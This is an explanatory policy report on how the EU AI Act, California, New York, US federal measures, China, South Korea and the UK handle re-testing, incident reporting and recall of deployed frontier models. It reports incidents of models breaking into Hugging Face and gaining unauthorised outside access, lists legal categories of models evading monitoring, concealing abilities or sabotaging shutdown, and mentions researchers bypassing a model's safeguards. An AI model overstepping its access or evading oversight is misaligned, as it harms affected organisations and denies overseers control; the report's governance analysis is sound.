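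The requirement for scheduled updates may also lapse early for models that newer ones have surpassed. By January 2027, six months after publishing GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, OpenAI could argue that Sol doesn't need a scheduled update because Astra has surpassed it and it is no longer "amongst" the company's most capable models. OpenAI would still have to update Sol's report if new evidence undermined it.

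One mistaken assessment can affect several models. The Code lets a developer do less testing on a model if its benchmark scores are no higher than those of a safe reference model and nothing else suggests greater risk. If the reference model later proves dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. Six months seems too long when the danger comes from a newly discovered ability that the other models may share.

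### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The deadlines are much tighter once a model has contributed to actual harm. The time runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
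| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible for an incident is enough to require a report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

None of these deadlines applies when a developer discovers that its model could break into a water company but nobody has used it to do so. The developer must update its Model Report, but has no fixed deadline for finishing the update. If someone then uses the model in an attack that shuts down a water company, the developer has two days to report it. Samwald and colleagues could have required developers to send the AI Office a short notice within a few days of confirming that a model is more dangerous than its report claims. A one-page notice would take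 the developer little effort, and the Office could start preparing while the tests continued.

### When the developer must act by itself

Signatories commit to supplying a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can reasonably be expected to become so soon, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess it again before proceeding. The restrictions can include changes to licences or permitted uses.

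The Code therefore contains a duty to recall, but each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them. The duty is hardest to apply between the discovery and the end of the new assessment. On a strict reading, the water company developer should stop supplying its model once its old reasoning has failed, until it has shown that the risk is acceptable. The developer could reply that it is still investigating and hasn't determined the risk to be unacceptable. The strict reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, because otherwise a developer could keep a model on sale longer by testing it more slowly.

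### The Commission's powers, from alert to recall

The Commission can act on its own information or on a warning from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). An alert could matter for a model that was trained with relatively little computing but turns out to be more capable than expected, because the Commission can then place it under the stricter duties for systemic-risk models.

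Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, such as its Model Reports and test results. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

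*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. It allows the European Commission to request a model's weights, the source code, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission sets a deadline for access in each request. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, which should make it harder for the developer to prepare its model for the test.

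After an evaluation, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk or to take the model off the market. It can first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments. The Commission can then make these legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. In the water company example, the developer might promise to block network intrusion requests from unverified users and let outside experts test the block.

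The Commission can reopen proceedings after a settlement if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. A later discovery that better elicitation had made the model much more dangerous would seem to qualify.

### When the Commission can request a recall

The Act is unclear about what has to happen before a recall. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of request that the Commission may make where "necessary and appropriate":

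- The developer must take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives, among other things.
- The developer must reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- The developer must restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The third item has no condition of its own. On a broad reading, the Commission can request a recall whenever it considers one necessary and appropriate, even if it hasn't evaluated the model. On a narrow reading, it can do so only as a last resort after an evaluation, because it would be odd to require more evidence for requesting a new classifier than for removing the whole model. The broad reading follows the wording more closely, but the narrow one fits the general EU principle that measures must be proportionate, and a company fighting a recall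 would surely argue for it.

Another problem is that the first item omits Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to tell a developer to re-test a deployed systemic-risk model when the developer has failed to do so. The Commission could instead run its own evaluation of the model or fine the developer for breaking Article 55.

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Under *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if a developer intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

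A fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. A company that makes a quarter of its sales in the EU would earn that much there in about six weeks. The fine might therefore cost less than withdrawing a successful model for three months, though a company that openly defied a recall would also risk further fines and lose customers. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could accumulate until the company complied, but it sets no rate for them.

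### Urgent measures

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

This option may work best against developers that have neglected their duties. If the water company developer ignored the hobbyist's program for months, the Commission could point to a likely breach of Article 55. If the developer promptly re-tested the model, reported the result and added a reasonable classifier, the Commission would find it harder to establish an infringement, even if the model was still dangerous. It could still argue that keeping an inadequately protected model on sale itself breaches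 the duty to reduce systemic risk. That argument seems right when the danger is clear, but much weaker when experts disagree about whether the new classifier is good enough.

A company might also challenge the power itself. The Commission adopted these rules under provisions of the Act that let it arrange evaluations and lay down safeguards for companies facing fines. The company could argue that those provisions don't let the Commission create a new way of taking models off the market. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the rules only set out how to do so in an emergency.

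### What "recall" means for a model

The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall cover AI systems, the finished products that people use. Article 93 uses the same words for models, which are components of those products. For a closed model, the words fairly clearly mean in practice that the developer and its cloud partners stop answering requests. But a bank's customer service program that relies on the model may then stop working, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the developer has to warn the bank, help it find a replacement or keep the model running for a few critical customers.

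The meaning is much less clear for an open-weight release, because the developer can't reach copies that other people hold. Article 93 applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop models and put them on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify or fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases, so the Commission couldn't normally use Article 93 against a business that runs its own customised copy.

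The Commission could still ask the developer to remove the files, request takedowns from hosting sites and publish a warning. Guidance setting out these steps in advance would help, because a developer facing a recall would otherwise have to work out what a recall requires while people were downloading the model. For closed models, the guidance could cover copies held by cloud partners and versions that customers have fine-tuned.

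A recall under the Act would also apply only to the EU market. A developer might comply by blocking European customers but keep selling the model elsewhere. An attacker outside Europe could still use it against a European water company, and an attacker in Europe could bypass the block. To prevent this, the Commission would need other governments to cooperate or the developer to withdraw the model everywhere.

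### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office held technical discussions with developers throughout the year before its enforcement powers began. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission still describes these discussions as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when they aren't enough. EU officials do use the threat of stronger action. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that the EU considered the law powerful enough because companies face massive fines "or even bans".

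The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who knows that a deployed model did much better in a recent test than in its Model Report can now report this to the Office.

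In October, the Commission took up that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

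It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents in which models escape during testing, a question raised by Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that models a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market are outside the Act's scope. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from developing systemic-risk models.

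The research exemption protects OpenAI better for the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a public product. Even if the test was exempt research, OpenAI learned something from it about a model it sells. The Code lists serious incidents and near misses as possible grounds for updating a Model Report. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI updated Sol's report, because signatories send the full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

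In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

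On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An investigation could lead to a fine without affecting access to the models.

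Past experience suggests the Commission will start investigations fairly quickly but finish them slowly. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer experienced staff. The civil society group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

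### From a hobbyist's program to a withdrawal

An invented timeline shows how long the full sequence could take. Suppose the water company developer has signed the Code, sells its model through an API and has an annual turnover of €2 billion. It confirms the hobbyist's result on a Monday, day 0. It keeps selling the model and adds a classifier that it believes makes the risk acceptable, but the Commission's experts later find ways around the classifier.

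| Day | Event | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer confirms that its model can break into the practice network | Code: update the Model Report in a "reasonable" time |
| 28 | Developer finishes its new tests | Code: at least 20 business days suggested for testing |
| 30 | Attacker seriously and irreversibly disrupts a real water company, and the developer learns that its model was involved | None |
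| 32 | Developer's initial incident report is due | Code: 2 days |
| 35 | Developer approves its updated Model Report | None |
| 42 | AI Office must have access to the updated report | Code: 5 business days |
| 45 | Scientific panel votes to send an alert | None |
| 46 | Commission requests information | None |
| 60 | Developer's answers are due, along with its next incident report | Commission: 14 days; Code: 4 weeks |
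| 63 | Commission requests access to the model | None |
| 70 | Developer must provide access | Commission: 7 days |
| 98 | Commission's experts finish their evaluation | None |
| 112 | Structured dialogue ends without an agreement | None |
| 113 | Commission requests withdrawal | None |
| 120 | Developer must have withdrawn the model | Commission: 7 days |

The Act lets the Commission set its own deadlines, so the ones in this table are guesses. The developer could send its updated Model Report up to 15 business days later if it provided a shorter interim report without delay and the AI Office thought it was acting in good faith.

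If the developer refused to withdraw the model, the Commission could send the developer preliminary findings a week later, on day 127. The developer would have until at least day 148 to reply, and the fine could be up to €60 million. The model might stay available throughout, because the Commission itself can't switch it off.

The Commission could avoid much of this delay, because the panel's alert and the structured dialogue are optional and it could ask for information and access at the same time. On the broad reading of Article 93, the Commission could request withdrawal on day 43, right after receiving the updated Model Report, and the developer would have to comply by day 50. On the narrow reading, it would need to complete an evaluation first.

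Those ten weeks could determine whether the withdrawal helps. In one of the earlier scenarios, a comparable open model appeared about three months after the hobbyist's program. A withdrawal on day 50 could give utilities several weeks to fix their systems before attackers have a substitute, but by day 120 attackers could already have downloaded one.

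## Duties and powers in the United States and other countries

American regulators have much weaker legal powers over AI developers than the European Commission has. California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, but neither requires a developer to re-test an unchanged model or lets an official order its removal. As of early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law that did either. The federal government used an export-control directive to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June.

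### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

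These large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, similar to the safety frameworks that many of them already had. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The annual review only has to cover the framework itself, so a company could review it every year without ever revisiting an old assessment of a model's capabilities.

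Developers also have to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The hobbyist's agent program doesn't modify the model, so it wouldn't trigger a new report. Each company explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, so a developer that updates its model every night might treat each update as too small to require a report.

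SB 53 can create a duty to re-test indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. If its framework commits it to testing every deployed model every six months, a missed test is a violation. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, and can even delete the six-month rule as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The original claim by the developer in the water company case, that its model couldn't break into the network, would probably fall under this exception, but repeating the claim after confirming the hobbyist's result probably wouldn't. The ban doesn't clearly require the developer to announce that it was wrong.

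### What California counts as an incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
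- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For hacking to count, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. Suppose an attacker uses the hobbyist's program against a real water company and causes $200 million in damage but no injuries. The EU's Code would require a report within two days if the disruption was serious and irreversible. California probably would not require a report, because the damage is too small and the attacker may have supervised the model.

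Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but not ordinary capability tests. A developer might therefore have to report finding that a deployed model had hidden a dangerous ability during an ordinary test. It would have no such duty if the test had missed the ability only because the evaluators used a poor agent program.

The state could also learn of an outdated assessment from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

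Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 18 hours of sales. The law doesn't give the state power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general could try to stop sales under another law, if one applies.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 left out several requirements from SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These included annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Requiring that ability would still have left open who could order the developer to use it.

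### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's law, including its size thresholds, annual framework review and reports for new or substantially modified models.

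The main difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amendment removed several provisions that would have mattered for models already in use. They are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the amendment replaced:

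| Subject | Earlier text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Annual review | Must account for changes in models' capabilities | Covers the framework in general |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Misleading statements | Ban includes omissions | Ban doesn't mention omissions |
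| Court orders | Attorney general can seek an injunction | Civil penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The earlier text also required developers to describe how they tested whether more computing power or other software could make a model more dangerous. The hobbyist's program is almost exactly that kind of software. If the developer had kept selling its model after confirming the result, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it, but would have had to show an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That would be hard to show for a single water company.

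New York's final law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office could require a short notice whenever a re-test contradicts a developer's published assessment. It also collects basic information about each large developer's ownership and contacts. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing this information, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

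California and New York both require one regular risk report, normally every three months, but it covers only models that developers use internally. Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. Neither state requires a similar report on models that the public uses, although more people could misuse them.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

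Federal policy relies on cooperation with developers. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

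The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework, but that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

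The order doesn't require a second test after release. The NSA could presumably run its benchmark on a deployed model, since the order refers to assessing "AI models" in general. But the order only provides for sharing the results with developers and researchers. If a model released in March reached the threshold in August because of a better agent program, the order wouldn't require its developer to do anything.

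The framework also covers only closed models, according to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This seems backwards, because testing before release matters most for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The government may have excluded them because many of the leading ones come from Chinese companies, which it can't easily persuade to take part.

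Another part of the order could help after a deployed model proves more capable than assessed. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A water company could use this help to defend itself even against attacks made with an open model that nobody can recall.

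### CAISI's voluntary tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but doesn't regulate them. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). Under the June order, the NSA decides which models to cover, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

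CAISI assesses some models after release, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could do the same with the water company developer's model by buying ordinary access, but would need the developer's cooperation to test a version without safeguards. If the result was alarming, CAISI could warn the developer, other agencies or the public, but it couldn't order the developer to restrict the model.

### The AI Kill Switch bill

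Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, so the incident probably had little influence on its wording.

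The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system through an API or other hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to cut off particular users, end all access and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. This "graduated deployment-corrections framework", as the bill calls it, closely resembles the toolkit that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

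The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
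- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

These events count only if they happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. So in the water company example, neither the hobbyist's result nor the developer's re-test would allow an order. The $200 million attack probably would allow one, since the developer didn't intend it. The government would have to wait for serious harm, even if several laboratories had already shown the model could cause it.

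The bill's exclusion of testing could also lead to a dispute in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the break-in, and the government could answer that the test stopped being structured once the models entered another company's systems. The government's reading makes more sense because the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. The bill would be clearer if it said that the exclusion ends when a model affects anyone outside the test.

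The procedure is more carefully designed. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and usage data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request is considered refused if the secretary does not answer within five days. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

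A company that disobeys an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company with less than $7.3 billion in annual revenue would lose money by ignoring a shutdown order, even if all its revenue came from the model.

The bill covers large companies that host open models but not people who run their own copies. A big cloud provider might have to stop serving a dangerous open model. But a smaller host would fall below the revenue threshold, and attackers could run the model on their own servers.

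Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill gained another cosponsor on 19 October (PolicyRisk, *HR9917*) but was not yet law in early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

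Federal law doesn't yet replace the Californian and New York rules. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* connects it with the June order. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the Colorado case concerns a different kind of rule.

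Congress could override state AI laws. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

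For re-testing alone, regular audits could improve on the state laws if auditors had to check whether old capability assessments were still accurate. If the auditors checked only that a company had followed its own policy, the states would lose their incident reports and get little in return.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Both states have partly prepared for one. Each can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

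### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates what public AI services produce. Under Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. If users break the law using the service, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off. Under Article 21, authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

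The Chinese measures create a duty to fix a model in use, but illegal content or conduct triggers it, not a new capability assessment. A laboratory result showing that a model could hack a water company might not trigger the duty. The measures apply to services for the public in China, so they don't help retrieve weights that a Chinese company has published worldwide.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties would seem to cover a model that proves more capable than expected, although the article sets no interval for testing.

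Article 40 lets the ministry investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. The ministry also can't issue an order unless there is a violation, and a company that had assessed its model properly and reported the result might not have committed one, even if the model was dangerous.

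The UK has one of the most experienced government testing teams, the AI Security Institute, but no law that obliges developers to act on its findings. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, including independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham put such principles ahead of the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September. An international agreement could cover developers outside Britain, but it will take time, and the institute needs a way to get a model restricted if it finds a serious problem before then.

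### Ad hoc and statutory powers

Governments without a recall law can still put pressure on a developer or adapt a power that Congress or Parliament created for something else. One advantage is that officials can respond to a particular model on the day they receive the evidence, without fitting it into definitions that lawmakers wrote years earlier. For example, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations falls outside California's SB 53, however dangerous it turns out to be. The state's Department of Technology will review that threshold every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

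Ad hoc action also makes secrecy easier. A public explanation of why a model is dangerous could show attackers what to try. For this reason, OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had attacked. A government may also have learned about the danger from classified tests.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, or point out a faulty test without seeing the evidence. Customers may lose a service without notice, and officials could use the same pressure to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call". The Federation of American Scientists' proposals for strengthening the order, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), call for verifiable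 evidence instead of faith in institutions.

A statute can preserve most of the speed and secrecy. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have to obey an order first and could get an answer to its objections within a week. The bill also exempts companies' confidential information from public-records laws. A "credible risk" of an incident is a suitable standard of evidence, but the bill applies it only to the milder measures that companies might have to be able to take, not to the secretary's power to order them.

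Congress could extend that standard to temporary orders. If reproducible tests showed that a deployed model was much more dangerous than its developer had reported, the secretary could restrict the dangerous use for two weeks while CAISI repeated the tests. The developer would see the evidence, in confidence if necessary, and could try to rebut it. The restriction would expire unless the new results supported it. Officials would sometimes restrict a harmless model, but only for a limited time.

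The table compares the rules in force with those due in January and the Kill Switch bill:

| Jurisdiction | Duty to re-test a deployed model | Duty to report | Power to restrict | Power to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Critical incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None in SB 53 | None in SB 53 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Critical incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None in the RAISE Act | None in the RAISE Act |
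| US federal government | None | None specific to frontier models | Ad hoc, such as export controls | None specific to AI |
| US Kill Switch bill, not yet law | None | Covered incidents: 15 days | Yes, after a covered incident | Shutdown of hosted models only |
| European Union | Yes, but details are in a voluntary code | Serious incidents: 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | Yes, but unclear for open weights |
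| China | No fixed schedule | Illegal content and use | Yes, after violations | Suspension of service only |
| South Korea | Risk assessment throughout the system's life, with no set interval | Results of risk management | Orders to stop or correct violations | None specific to AI models |
| United Kingdom | None | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |

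## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models the company had released three days earlier. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Such controls normally govern shipments of sensitive technology.

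### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations that use its models to defend software. Anthropic had therefore already judged the underlying model dangerous without safeguards. The later dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, not about that judgement.

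Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

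The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models off the market. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign national. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

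The two sides describe that Friday differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. Senior officials said they used export controls as a last resort after spending hours asking Anthropic to work with them, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be true if all those hours fell on that Friday.

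Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's strongest models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. These concerns may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards could hardly make it more dangerous.

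### How a prompt can count as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used such letters for products bound for China, including some of Nvidia's in 2025. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation.

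American export law covers technology as well as goods, and defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals. So if letting people use a model releases the technology in it, Anthropic exported Fable 5 every time a foreign national sent it a prompt, even from an office in California.

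That "if" is the weakest part of the argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

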